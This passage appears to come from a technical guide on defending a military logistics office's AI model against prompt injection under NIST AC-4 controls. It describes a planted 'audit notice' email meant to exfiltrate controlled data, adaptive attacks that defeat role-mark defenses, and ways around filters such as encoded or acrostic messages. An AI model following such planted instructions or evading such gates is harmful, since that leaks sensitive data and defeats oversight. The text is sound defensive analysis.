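This mark covers every token, so it is present throughout even a long email. However, the later layers still process instructions and data together, and training determines whether the model follows instructions in rotated text. Edelman and colleagues note that the developers of several related designs reported better resistance to injections but did not test them against text that imitates role markers.

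### Success rates under adaptive attack

Developers usually test these marks on a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defense and keeps adjusting the attack, as a determined opponent would. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive tests on twelve defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

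Attacks from the fixed list succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained with a version of the SecAlign method, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried, although the attacks only had to make the model print a set phrase. In a separate competition, more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting.

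Those results are more than a year old, and training has improved since. Guo and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that kept searching for messages that would break the hierarchy. A short program, rather than another model, graded each answer. Average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks. The model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, winning 66% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

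This is real progress, but a failure rate of 11.8% is high when an attacker can send as many emails as they like. If each email independently had that chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten would succeed is about 72%.

Edelman and colleagues reported less encouraging results in October 2026. They gave models the malicious tasks from AgentDojo's office workspace, once as a real user request and once in a tool result that imitated the user. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks when the request was real and 29.7% when it was imitated. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 49.8% and 47.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished the two better, at 34.8% and 22.0%. The comparison with real requests separates confusion about the source from a general refusal to do harm. In a simpler test with harmless tasks, the imitation succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except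 Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5% of the time.

The test favored the attacker because the planted text reached the model without filtering or character escaping. A product that cleans its tool results may do better. But ordinary code does the cleaning, so a better result wouldn't show that the model follows the marks.

### Whether a model can have an internal boundary

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that better marks will solve the problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that marks and training try to add a boundary between instructions and data that language models don't have internally. A database with prepared statements keeps the two separate, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

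He therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk from a model. He accepts that marks make attacks harder, but recommends putting more effort into deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. In interim advice of August 2026, the NCSC similarly advised organizations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

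Developers can reasonably reply that next-token prediction doesn't rule out a boundary, because the prediction can depend on the role tokens, and an outsider can't forge the real ones. On this view, the model has the information it needs to identify the source, so its mistakes are a failure of training. Guo and colleagues' gains carried over to attacks their model had not seen in training, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of known attacks. Edelman and colleagues accept that suitable training data may entirely solve the kind of confusion they studied.

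The reply shows that David C's conclusion doesn't follow from next-token prediction alone. But nobody has shown that training produces a dependable boundary. After Edelman and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading wording, it identified the source of text correctly at most 36.2% of the time when the formatting was misleading. Training against misleading formatting gave no protection against misleading wording. An agency that buys a model can't easily find out which of these methods the model has learned.

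Even with a perfect boundary, the office would still need its flow rule on which fields of a record an outside email may change.

### What "enforce" requires

AC-4 requires a system to "enforce" approved authorizations. One could argue that marks for the model, such as role tokens, may meet this requirement even if the model occasionally ignores them. NIST's examples of enforcement include message filters, which also make mistakes.

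A filter sits between the sender and the destination and stops any message it rejects. A role token can prevent a harmful call only by influencing the model, and if the model doesn't follow the token, the call goes ahead. The office is therefore relying on the model, the component it needs to restrain, to restrain itself after reading the attacker's text.

NIST also advises organizations to consider the trustworthiness of mechanisms critical to flow enforcement. The measured rates are poor evidence of trustworthiness because they vary widely with the attacker's effort. The office should still use the best-trained model it can get, since fewer bad calls mean fewer refusals and alarms. But in its security plan, it should describe marks for the model as risk reduction and name a different mechanism as the one that enforces AC-4.

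### Recording the source of each argument

That mechanism can be a check on a tool call's arguments, which are the values the model fills in, such as a recipient or a date. The application records where each value came from, and ordinary code compares that record with a rule just before the call runs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists what such a record should contain: the tool, its field definitions, the argument values, the result, and whatever later used the result.

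Recording the sources of each argument is more useful than giving the whole call a single label. In a call to "update record", the new date may come from the supplier's email, but the choice of record should come from the officer. A single label would either block the correction or let the email determine which record is changed. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes PACT, a system that tags each value with its sources, its level of trust and any conditions it has yet to meet. When the program combines values, the result keeps all the sources and conditions and takes the lowest level of trust, much like a join. PACT then checks each argument against a rule for its role in the call.

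The record is only as reliable as whatever writes it. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), the agent submits each tool call with a note of where every argument came from. The system removes the notes before the tool runs and uses them to build a graph of how values pass between calls. However, a model misled by the audit notice could also give a false source for the address. The office should accept such a note only if separate code confirms it, for example by finding the value in the source the model named.

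An argument can depend on a text without repeating its words, so searching for the value isn't enough either. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a monitor with access only to the inputs and outputs of tools can't detect how the model turned the text into an argument. The paper treats as an open question whether anyone can add full source tracking to an existing agent without access to the model's internals.

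### Context-to-Execution Integrity

One way around this difficulty is to keep untrusted text away from whatever fills in the important arguments. Santos-Grueiro's CXI system (*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, 2026) is built on this principle and divides every tool's fields into classes. "Protected" fields select or authorize an action, and include the tool itself, the recipient of a message and any approval. Other fields may contain copied outside text, but that text has no authority over what the tool does.

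CXI records influence as well as copying. If the audit notice leads the model to write to a contractor already in the office's address book, the gate still blocks the message, because outside text influenced the choice of address.

Outside text can reach a protected field only through a "typed release". Trusted code takes one narrow value, such as a file path or a time, checks it, and releases it for one named field. The release is a small endorsement that doesn't extend to any other field. A call then goes through six steps:

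1. The gate writes down the exact call in a standard form, called a manifest.
2. It checks that every protected field has a permitted source.
3. If the receiving system will interpret a value as code or commands, it checks the precise effect.
4. It checks that someone with authority wanted this call to happen at all.
5. It uses up a single-use permission that is valid only for this manifest.
6. It runs exactly the call in the manifest.

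If a source is unknown or the call changes after the checks, the gate refuses the call.

The evidence for where a field's text came from depends on who runs the model. An organization that runs an open model can have it generate each protected field separately, from a prompt that contains only trusted text and valid releases, and can keep technical records of how the model generated it. With a hosted model, the application can control which text it sends to the component that fills in a field, but it can't inspect the provider's internal processing. The logistics office would probably use a hosted model, but it could still show an assessor that the request used to fill in the recipient didn't contain the email.

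In Santos-Grueiro's tests, which included 720 runs on AgentDojo and 400 programming tasks, the gate let through no call with an unauthorized field, effect or trigger. The agent completed 231 of the programming tasks safely. In 73 others its output had the wrong form, in 61 the gate had no authorization for the effect, and in 35 an authorized action did not solve the task. Strict checking therefore noticeably reduced the number of tasks completed, though poor output from the models accounted for many of the failures.

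Santos-Grueiro found zero unauthorized calls, but he counted a call as unauthorized if it broke the policy he had written. The result shows that the gate applied its policy consistently, but the policy could still be wrong. His own review of 24 tools with 149 fields initially found 18 problems, half of them serious, such as fields that accepted an approval written in ordinary prose. The logistics assistant has only two tools that act, so its policy would be much shorter, but someone other than its author should still review it.

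The tests also allow a comparison between telling a model the rules and enforcing them. Open models chose an unauthorized value in 196 of 300 adversarial cases without the rules in their prompt, and in 67 with them. For hosted models, the number fell from 85 of 400 to none. A prompt can clearly help a lot, and it was sufficient for the hosted models in these cases. The gate stopped unauthorized choices whether or not the prompt worked.

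In a set of 20 attack cases, an approximation of argument checking alone stopped 12, while the full design stopped all 20. Some of the eight attacks that argument checking missed had acceptable arguments, but nobody with authority had asked for the call. Santos-Grueiro designed the cases around CXI's own distinctions, so the gap may be smaller in practice. Step 4 is still important for the office, because the officer may never have requested a message, even if its recipient is permitted.

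A later system, *PACE* (2026), also decides whether to allow a call at the last tool boundary before an outside effect. *PACE* warns that the protection can be lost if a program then restores a blocked call or rewrites an approved one, because the sources and effects may no longer match what the gate checked. The version with the full guarantee checks the final call again, while the version used in the experiments permits restored calls and declared repairs. An office that buys such a product should find out which version it will run.

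The gate also has to cover every route to the outside. If the assistant can run a script that contacts the mail server directly, it can bypass even a perfect check on "send mail". The NCSC's warning about safeguards in agent frameworks applies here. The office should run the gate as a separate service that holds the mail server's password, so that the assistant has no other way to send a message.

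### A recipient from an outside email

In the attack on the logistics office, the model reads the supplier's email and then proposes a call to "send mail". The table shows how a gate like CXI's, together with the office's own flow table, would treat each part of the call.

| Part of the call | Proposed value | Source | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to send mail | One new message | The audit notice; the officer requested only a comparison and a correction | Refuse |
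| Recipient | An unknown outside address | The body of the supplier's email | Refuse, because no release covers this field |
| Subject | A reference to an audit | Model output based on the email | Allow as text without authority |
| Body | The stock table | The CUI supply file | Allow as text, but refuse under the flow table's rule on CUI |

The gate can refuse based on the recipient alone. Like the firewall in NIST's example, it checks a claim of authority against where the text arrived, so it doesn't have to recognize the audit notice as an attack or judge whether the request sounds official.

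The last row shows a limit of argument checks. CXI protects actions from outside influence but doesn't prevent the disclosure of secrets. If the officer had named the recipient and requested a message, a stock table in the message body could have passed every influence check. The office therefore also needs its confidentiality labels.

A legitimate reply to the supplier shows how a permitted address can reach the same field:

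1. The officer asks the assistant to tell the supplier that the record is now correct. This request authorizes one message.
2. Ordinary code finds the supplier in the office's contact list and puts the listed address in the recipient field. The model does not write the address.
3. The model drafts the body. Because outside text and CUI are in its context, the officer and an official with release authority must approve the draft.
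4. The gate records the recipient and the approved text in a manifest, and the mail server sends exactly that message once.
5. The log stores the source of each field and the names of the people who approved the message, which supports the attribution that AC-4(17) is meant to provide.

If the supplier's email gives a new address for replies, the application can show that address to the officer as a proposed change to the contact list. It should not release the address automatically just because the email passed the mail server's authentication.

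An attacker who has taken over the supplier's account can also read mail sent to the old address. No record of sources will reveal this, because the address did come from the contact list. The official who approves the text is then the main protection for any CUI in it.

Officers can also erase the source by accident. If an officer pastes the supplier's email into his own request, the application records the audit notice as the officer's words, and both the role token and the gate's records will be wrong. The office can reduce this risk by giving officers a button that attaches an email to a request, so that the application fetches the text and records its source.

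## Separating trusted and untrusted processing

A gate on tool calls acts after the model has read the audit notice and responded to it. The office can also build the assistant so the model that chooses the tool calls never reads the notice. SP 800-53 has controls for this separation, but they describe processes and network traffic, so the office has to work out where the boundary belongs in an assistant.

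### Processing domains, separate flows and isolated processes

The enhancement AC-4(2) requires a system to enforce its flow policies with "protected processing domains", which NIST describes as processing spaces that have controlled interactions with other processing spaces. Its example is domain and type enforcement, in which the system assigns each process to a domain and each piece of information to a type. Rules determine which types a domain may access, which domains may signal each other, and when a process may move to another domain. In the logistics office, a process in a "mail reading" domain could open outside email but not the supply records.

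AC-4(21) requires an agency to separate information flows "logically or physically". The agency chooses the mechanisms and the types of information to keep apart. NIST's examples include inbound and outbound traffic, and information at different classification levels. According to myctrl.tools' *AC-4(21) Information Flow Enforcement*, the enhancement applies at the Defense Department's impact levels 4, 5 and 6, but the department specifies neither the mechanisms nor the types. A military office therefore can't assume that a cloud provider at one of those levels keeps outside email apart from controlled unclassified information (CUI).

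One stated purpose of AC-4(21) is to keep information from being "commingled while in transit". This probably covers requests to a hosted model, because each one sends the supply file and the supplier's email together over a network to the provider, although text in the context window could be considered in process rather than in transit. An office that lists CUI and outside text as types to keep apart would break its own rule by sending such a request.

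The process isolation control, SC-39, requires a separate execution domain for each running process. Commercial operating systems can do this by giving each process its own region of memory, so processes communicate only through functions the system controls. This isolation can stop a program that reads email from altering the program that plans tool calls, but it doesn't help if the application gives both programs the same email. The office therefore also needs a rule about what each program may receive.

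### Whether one context can hold two domains

Suppose the developers declare that the system prompt is one processing domain and the supplier's email another, with role tokens as the border between them. The argument against this has three steps:

1. Processing domains need controlled interactions, so some mechanism must be able to permit or refuse what passes between them.
2. A model computes each new token from all the text before it, and no separate code stands between the system prompt and the email during that computation.
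3. The interactions between the two texts are therefore uncontrolled, and the context is a single domain.

The order of the text creates only a one-way boundary between the system prompt and the email. In the usual kind of language model, the email can't change how the model represents the system prompt, because the prompt comes first. However, the tool call comes after both texts and can depend on both. A developer could modify the model so that a tool call can't draw on the email in any way, but the email would then in effect be in another context.

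Role tokens reduce the email's influence, but they are not enough to control the interaction, because the model itself has to apply them and adaptive attacks often succeed anyway. For current models, the boundary between trusted and untrusted processing therefore has to fall between contexts.

One model can serve two domains if each run starts from a context that contains nothing from the other domain, not even a summary. This is similar to "periods processing" in NIST's glossary, in which one system handles information of different sensitivities at different times and operators purge the system in between.

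### Whether an outside email comes from another security domain

A processing domain is a space where software runs, while a security domain is defined by its policy and authority. Fifteen of AC-4's enhancements apply only to transfers between security domains, so the office also needs to know whether the supplier's email moves from one security domain to another.

There is a good case that mail between a supplier and an office crosses security domains, because the supplier runs its own mail system under its own rules and the office has no authority over it. On this view, an office that selects AC-4(15) must examine incoming mail for information it has prohibited, such as malicious code. If it selects AC-4(24), it must convert incoming data into a standard internal form and regenerate it. AC-4(23), which requires changes to information that the office may not release, would cover outgoing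 mail.

The opposing argument is that the fifteen enhancements could cover the mail server but not the assistant's context, because the email has already crossed into the office's domain by the time the assistant reads it. Once the mail server accepts a message, the office holds it under its own policy and authority. The application then copies it from one office system to another. NIST's text partly supports this argument, since it refers to transfers between *systems* in different domains. The argument doesn't work for web pages, which the application may fetch directly from someone else's server.

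If "security domain" is read broadly, every prompt to a hosted model and every reply could count as a transfer between domains, because the provider is also a separate authority. If the office had selected AC-4(14), which requires fully enumerated formats, it could hardly send the model ordinary prose. A narrow reading would leave the office without these enhancements where planted instructions cause harm.

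The office can avoid both problems by defining the border itself. NIST's definition gives each security domain a single authority, but one authority can run several domains. The glossary also covers systems that hold resources from different security domains and keep them separate. The office can therefore write a separate policy for the process that reads outside text and name that process as a security domain in its security plan. Any of the fifteen enhancements the office selects would then apply when information leaves that process.

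An office that rejects this approach can still use AC-4(2), AC-4(8) on policy filters, AC-4(9) on human review, AC-4(17) and AC-4(21), which don't depend on a transfer between security domains. Either way, the office needs a design with a real boundary, because labeling part of a context as a domain doesn't separate it from the rest.

### A planner that never reads the email

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed an early design of this kind. A privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model without tools. Ordinary code passes values between them as named variables, as in FIDES, but the privileged model can never read those values. In the logistics office, the privileged model would ask the quarantined model for the delivery date in the supplier's email and pass the answer to "update record" without seeing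 the email or the answer.

The quarantined model may follow the audit notice, but it can only return a strange value for the date. The design guarantees that planted text can't choose a tool call, provided that the code never passes a variable's contents to the privileged model and the officer's request contains no planted text. An officer who pastes the email into the request defeats this design and all the later ones.

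The pattern separates text by trust, not by sensitivity. The supply file comes from office staff, so the privileged model is allowed to read it and use the mail tool in the same session. The model could still email CUI to the wrong person by mistake.

In *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) built a similar separation into a system called f-secure and proved a property of it. A planning model writes one step at a time in a fixed format, naming the tool and any earlier results the step needs. A rule-based executor runs the step, and a security monitor then determines which results the planner may read.

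The monitor checks each item separately, so the plan can respond to trusted information. In one example, a user asks the assistant to notify a manager if any emailed budget exceeds $1,000. The planner reads two emails from colleagues, and the monitor withholds a third that an attacker sent. A merged file's label is the join of its sources' labels.

The guarantee is a form of noninterference in which the protected output is the plan:

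Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂] whenever Q₁ and Q₂ contain the same trusted information

Here π is the sequence of steps, q is the user's request, and Q₁ and Q₂ are two versions of all the information the system can reach. Rewriting the audit notice therefore doesn't change the probability of any plan. The proof assumes that the tools are trustworthy and the labels are correct. An implementer should also examine failures, because f-secure requests a new step from the planner when a step fails. If an attacker's file can cause the failure, the failure may leak information about the file to the planner.

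In the logistics office, the f-secure planner couldn't receive the result of comparing the two dates, because that result depends on an outside email. It could still copy the email's date into the record every time, which changes nothing if the dates already match, but it couldn't limit warehouse alerts to late deliveries. *SPA* also notes that f-secure doesn't check the trustworthiness of every tool argument, so an untrusted value can still reach a tool through a valid plan.

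### A program written before the email arrives

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, lets ordinary code make decisions that depend on untrusted data. The privileged model translates the officer's request into a complete program before the assistant reads any outside text. A simplified program for the office might be:

```
email  = get_latest_email(supplier)
record = get_record(supplier)
date   = ask_quarantined_model("Find the delivery date", email)

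if date != record.delivery_date:
    update_record(supplier, date)
```

The audit notice is inside `email`, which only the quarantined model reads. No line of the program sends mail, so the notice can't cause the assistant to send any. The email can still determine whether the last line runs, because the comparison uses its date. An outsider can therefore choose between the branches that the officer's request produced, but can't add a new one.

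CaMeL's interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may receive it. Before a tool runs, the tool's policy checks this information. For instance, the policy for "update record" could accept a date from a supplier's email only when updating that supplier's own deliveries. *SPA* points out that such policies can express rules that simple labels cannot, but that the guarantee then depends on someone writing each policy correctly and completely.

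CaMeL uses a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that this still leaves features that make flows hard to analyze before a program runs, such as reflection, which lets a program inspect or modify itself, and error handling that changes the order of execution. The paper recommends a small language designed for security.

SPA, published in August 2026, has a language of this type. Its planner runs once per request and writes a plan from six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, show something to the user, branch, or repeat. Arguments can't contain calculations, so a checker can find every dependency without running the plan. With the office's labels, the checker would calculate the label L of each step as:

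L = pc ⊔ L₁ ⊔ … ⊔ Lₙ

L₁ to Lₙ are the labels of the values the step uses, and pc is the joined label of the request and the decisions that led to the step. Including pc in L accounts for implicit flows. A tool may run only if L ⊑ the tool's ceiling. SPA's language also prevents the "rich" trick that leaked an account balance from CaMeL, because a plan can't change a variable after setting it or use a value outside the branch where it was set.

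SPA would reject the office's program. The condition compares an untrusted date with a CUI record, so everything inside the branch is labeled at least (CUI, untrusted). That exceeds the (CUI, trusted) ceiling for record updates, and the checker rejects the whole plan before any tool runs. The planner doesn't get a second attempt, because it might use the checker's feedback to revise an unsafe plan until it passed. The officer could instead ask only to see the two dates and then correct the record by hand. SPA applies a separate policy to what it displays and blanks out forbidden items without rejecting the plan.

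SPA's guarantee depends on the user's request, the labels and the tool policies being correct. In its ordinary mode, the planner also reads tool descriptions, so a malicious outside tool could include instructions in its description. An optional mode hides the descriptions, but about three quarters of test runs in that mode failed because SPA couldn't match the plan to the available tools. The logistics office wrote its own two tools, so it has little need for that mode.

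### Labels on stored results

The office's flow table forbids the assistant from keeping notes based on outside text, because the model might later read instructions planted in them. SPA's memory is a less restrictive option. It stores each result as a value, its label, and a description of the value's format, its meaning and the request that produced it.

A later planner sees only the descriptions, which an earlier planner wrote before any tool ran, so outside text could not influence them. If the new plan needs the stored value, it must include a "retrieve" step, which restores the original label.

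For example, if the officer has saved a carrier's shipping schedule, a later planner can see that the schedule exists but can't read the carrier's text. With a memory like this, the office could replace the ban in its flow table with a rule that allows outside text into storage only with its label and prevents any planner from reading that text.

### Sub-agents that lose privileges after reading

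A plan written in advance can't adapt to what an email contains. *Language-Based Agent Control* (May 2026) describes a way for an agent to read first and then decide what to do. In the paper's ELBA system, the agent acts by writing programs in Haskell, a language where a program's type shows what outside effects it can have. A type checker examines each program before it runs. If a developer requires a program that only returns a whole number, the agent can't use that program to delete files, whatever a user enters.

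In the logistics office, the main agent could start a sub-agent in an isolated computation to find the delivery date. The sub-agent's label rises when it reads the supplier's email, and it returns the date sealed with that label. The main agent can then pass the date, without reading it, to a tool that accepts labeled values.

Unlike a quarantined model, the sub-agent keeps its tools, but the tools check its current label. After reading the email, it could still search the supplier's earlier messages for a missing order number. If it tried to change a supply record, the tool would block the change. An agent can give a sub-agent fewer permissions than its own, but not more.

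The paper proves that any property the language's type system guarantees for all accepted programs still holds when those programs call agents, provided that the agents' code passes the type check before it runs. Some protections come instead from an existing Haskell library that checks the labels while the program runs. The office would still have to express its flow table correctly in types and labels. It would also have to write the surrounding application in the same language, which could mean replacing much of an existing assistant.

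### Attack and completion rates

Willison proposed a design without testing it, so the measurements come from the later systems. In the table, "checks" means the rules on data flow, which the developers could turn off while keeping the rest of the design.

| System and test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| f-secure, with GPT-4 Turbo | None, compared with 28.7% and 44.5% for an ordinary agent in two settings | 95% to 100%, compared with 90% to 100% for an ordinary agent |
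| CaMeL, with four recent models on AgentDojo's Slack tasks | None, with or without checks | 4 to 6 of 21 with checks; 13 to 17 without |
| ELBA, with the same models and tasks | None, with or without checks | 8 to 10 of 21 with checks; 14 to 18 without |
| SPA, with GPT-5.4-nano on all of AgentDojo | None of 949 with checks; 4 without | 29.0% with checks; 53.0% without |
| SPA, on a version of AgentDojo with several requests per task | 0.2% with checks; 0.3% without | 35.3% with checks; 62.5% without |

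The rows aren't directly comparable because Wu and colleagues measured f-secure's task completion on short tool-use exercises, separately from the attacks. Its high score shows that the planning format works, but is weak evidence that f-secure can handle requests that depend on a stranger's email.

ELBA's developers ran the comparison with CaMeL on 21 tasks, too few for a precise estimate. The difference also appeared in larger tests under attack, where ELBA completed 40 to 52 of 105 tasks with checks on and CaMeL completed 22 to 30. Some of the difference may come from the policies, since ELBA's developers wrote a new kind of policy for their own system. ELBA also took about three times as long to run, because it calls the model again as new data arrives.

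SPA's checker rejected about 53% of the plans in the single-request test, usually because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. A small model wrote the plans, so a larger one might do better. Hiding stored values from the planner had a much smaller effect. Without the checks, SPA completed 65.9% of the multi-request tasks when the planner could read stored values and 62.5% when it could see only descriptions. SPA's developers acknowledge that the attack they used was a weak test of instructions that stay in memory until a later request.

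The most useful security result comes from a further test of ELBA. Its developers assumed that an injection would always reach its target. Whenever a sub-agent read planted text, they removed its original task and left the attacker's text as its only instructions. They made 735 attempts with each model. With checks on, none of the attacks succeeded. With checks off, between 114 and 310 succeeded, depending on the model. (The developers reviewed 29 apparent successes across all the runs and excluded them, because the sub-agent had only opened a harmless fixed web address.)

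This test depends much less on how well a particular model resists persuasion, so an agency should ask a vendor for a similar one. It also shows that a separate context isn't enough by itself, because a sub-agent that reads outside text and keeps unrestricted tools can do as much damage as a single agent. Under these attacks, the checks reduced the share of tasks ELBA completed from 67% to 76% without them to 40% to 48% with them.

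### Domains for the logistics office

The office could combine parts of these designs and use the following domains to fill in AC-4(2).

| Domain | What it may read | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The officer's request, the tool descriptions and descriptions of stored results | Write a plan |
| Outside reader | One email or web page, and one question from the plan | Return a value in a fixed form, labeled untrusted |
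| CUI reader | One supply file, and one question from the plan | Return a value labeled CUI |
| Interpreter | The plan and all stored values, with their labels | Run the plan and submit tool calls to the gate |
| Gate | Each proposed call and the sources of its arguments | Send mail and update records under the flow table |

The planner and the two readers are model runs with separate contexts, while the interpreter and the gate are ordinary code. The planner sends its plan only to the interpreter, and the readers return their answers only to the interpreter. No context moves from one domain to another. After a reader returns its answer, the application discards that reader's context. These rules cover the access, signaling and transitions in NIST's example of domain and type enforcement.

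The separate readers also support AC-4(21), because the supply file and the email are never sent to the model provider in the same request. The provider still handles both, so the office depends on it to keep the requests apart on its servers. On its own machines, the office can satisfy SC-39 by running the interpreter and the gate as separate processes. SPA can isolate tools more strongly by running each one in a temporary container with no network access, a read-only file system and a time limit. That would suit a tool that only converts file formats, but not "send mail" or "update record", which need a connection.

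### False answers and instructions in documents

The outside reader can't send mail, but it can still return a false date, as can the isolated model in FIDES. The plan then runs as the officer intended, and the wrong date reaches the gate. Wu and colleagues give the example of a web page that contains an instruction not to summarize any web content. The model that reads the page may follow the instruction, leaving the user without a summary even though the plan was sound.

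An answer can also cause harm without another tool call. If the officer asks for a summary of the email, planted text could cause the reader to add that the supplier needs the stock figures by telephone before noon, and the officer might then make the call. The assistant should show the officer which parts of an answer came from outside text, which the interpreter can identify from the labels.

Separation also makes some legitimate requests difficult. Suppose the officer writes, "Follow the return procedure in the supplier's email." The planner can't read the procedure, so it can't write the steps in advance. CaMeL would need a program for instructions its planner hasn't seen, and SPA would reject any plan in which untrusted text controlled a protected tool. An ELBA sub-agent could read the procedure and carry out the harmless steps, such as finding the order number, but it would have to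 stop before changing a record.

The officer can get around this by reading the email and typing the necessary steps as a new request. This takes time, but it leaves the decision to someone with the authority to make it. If the office often returns goods to the same supplier, a staff member can check the procedure once and save an approved copy in the office's files. The office can then allow the planner to read that copy as trusted text.

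## Content filters, fixed formats and human review

Separate contexts keep the audit notice away from the planner, but some information still has to pass between the contexts. The outside reader returns a delivery date, the officer receives a summary, and the supplier gets a reply. Several AC-4 enhancements cover inspecting information as it passes from one context to another. They work well on data with a fixed structure and much less well on ordinary prose.

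### Policy filters and unstructured text

AC-4(8) requires an agency to use "policy filters" as a basis for flow decisions. The agency defines the filters and names the flows they cover. According to NIST, a filter can check structure, such as file length, field size and data type, or content, such as specific words, listed values, value ranges and hidden content. The logistics office could check both the structure and content of a delivery date by requiring exactly ten characters and a date within the next year.

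An email is harder to filter. NIST classes written language, like images and audio, as unstructured data because its structure doesn't help in writing rules about how sensitive it is or where it may go. If the office blocked every email containing the word "audit", it would lose legitimate emails about audits, and the attacker could write "stock review" instead. NIST doesn't exempt such text from AC-4(8), so an office that names outside email as a covered flow still needs a filter for it.

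The agency must also choose whether to block, strip, modify or quarantine data "after a filter processing failure". That phrase could mean that the filter crashed or that the data broke a rule, two events that NIST separates in AC-4(29). The wording sounds more like a crash, but the list of options fits rejected data better, because a system can strip out a forbidden part only if the filter worked and found one. The agency should write a rule for both events. For outside email, quarantine is the safest choice in either case, because stripping only the suspicious sentence would leave in place any instruction the filter had missed.

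### Encodings and embedded data

A language model can often read text that a filter can't. For example, Base64 represents any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and many models can decode it. An attacker could encode the audit notice this way, or use the notice to instruct the assistant to encode the stock table before sending it.

AC-4(4) covers unrecognized encodings as well as encryption. The agency can decode the data, block it, end the session or define another method. An attacker can invent an encoding and explain it in the same email, so the office can't list every encoding in advance. Blocking whatever the filter doesn't recognize as ordinary words, numbers or addresses is more practical. That rule would still pass a message in which the first letters of the sentences spell out a stock level.

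AC-4(5) limits the embedding of one data type in another, such as a spreadsheet inside a compressed archive attached to an email. NIST recommends prohibiting more levels of embedding than the inspection tools can handle. The office could let the assistant read the body of an email and a plain PDF attachment, but withhold anything nested more deeply.

This does little about the audit notice itself. The notice and the delivery dates are both plain text in the same message, so a tool that recognizes data types finds nothing embedded. They differ in meaning, and only something that interprets language can detect that difference.

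### Classifiers for injected instructions

AC-4(15) requires a system to check transfers between security domains for "unsanctioned information" and block it. This applies here if the office has named its outside reader as a security domain. NIST's examples are malicious code, disruptive executable code and information unsuitable for release. The agency defines the list, so the office could add "instructions addressed to the assistant".

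The usual tool for finding such instructions is a classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a passage contains an injection. The office sets a threshold above which the classifier raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen classifiers on the text that tools return to agents. To obtain harmless text, he ran the correct tool calls for each task in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a customer-service simulation, without any language model or attack. He then planted attacks and repeated the same calls. At the classifiers' default thresholds, false-alarm rates on the harmless results ranged from zero to more than 90%. One classifier scored the message "Password updated." as certain to be an attack. Another flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless results, which would have stopped 69.1%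 of the tasks, because a task usually needs several results.

Liu also set each threshold so that 1% of harmless results caused an alarm. The best classifier, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. Nine of the fifteen classifiers caught less than 30% in AgentDojo. The test favored the classifiers, since Liu chose the thresholds on the same data he used for testing and the attackers did not adapt to the defense.

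A filter's high score on one benchmark is weak evidence that it will do well on another. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The training data also included most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard detected these no better than the ones it hadn't been trained on. The surrounding format mattered more than the wording of the attack. Some developers report false-alarm rates below 1%, which *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) similarly attributes to test data that matches the training data, using the example of a classifier with a reported rate of 0.5%.

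*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reported much worse results on 47,611 examples. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the four models tested caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. One of them, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, caught 69.4% of the AgentDojo attacks in Liu's test but only 1.2% of the attacks in this one. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the attacks, since 86% of those in the later test came from BIPIA, where Liu also found that Prompt Guard 2 did badly. An office that wants to know its own detection rate has to test on its own mail and records.

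A general-purpose model can act as the classifier, but its performance then depends on the wording of the question. Fomin (2026) compared four wordings in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Detection of indirect injections ranged from 11%, with 1.4% false alarms, to 93%, with 18.9% false alarms.

### Ten malicious passages in 10,000

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the assistant reads 10,000 outside passages a day and 10 of them are malicious. The classifier detects 95% of attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless passages:

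Real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

Missed attacks: 10 × 0.05 = 0.5

The office gets about 109 alarms a day, and fewer than one in eleven is real. On average, one attack still gets through every two days. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

Few of the measured classifiers are as good as the one in this example. The table applies their detection rates to the same 10,000 passages, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%.

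| Detection rate | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example, 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Horizon-Labs on AgentDojo, 82.2% | 8.2 | 1.8 | 8% |
| Lan and colleagues' best model, 12.5% | 1.2 | 8.8 | 1% |
| PIGuard on AgentDojo, 2.1% | 0.2 | 9.8 | 0.2% |

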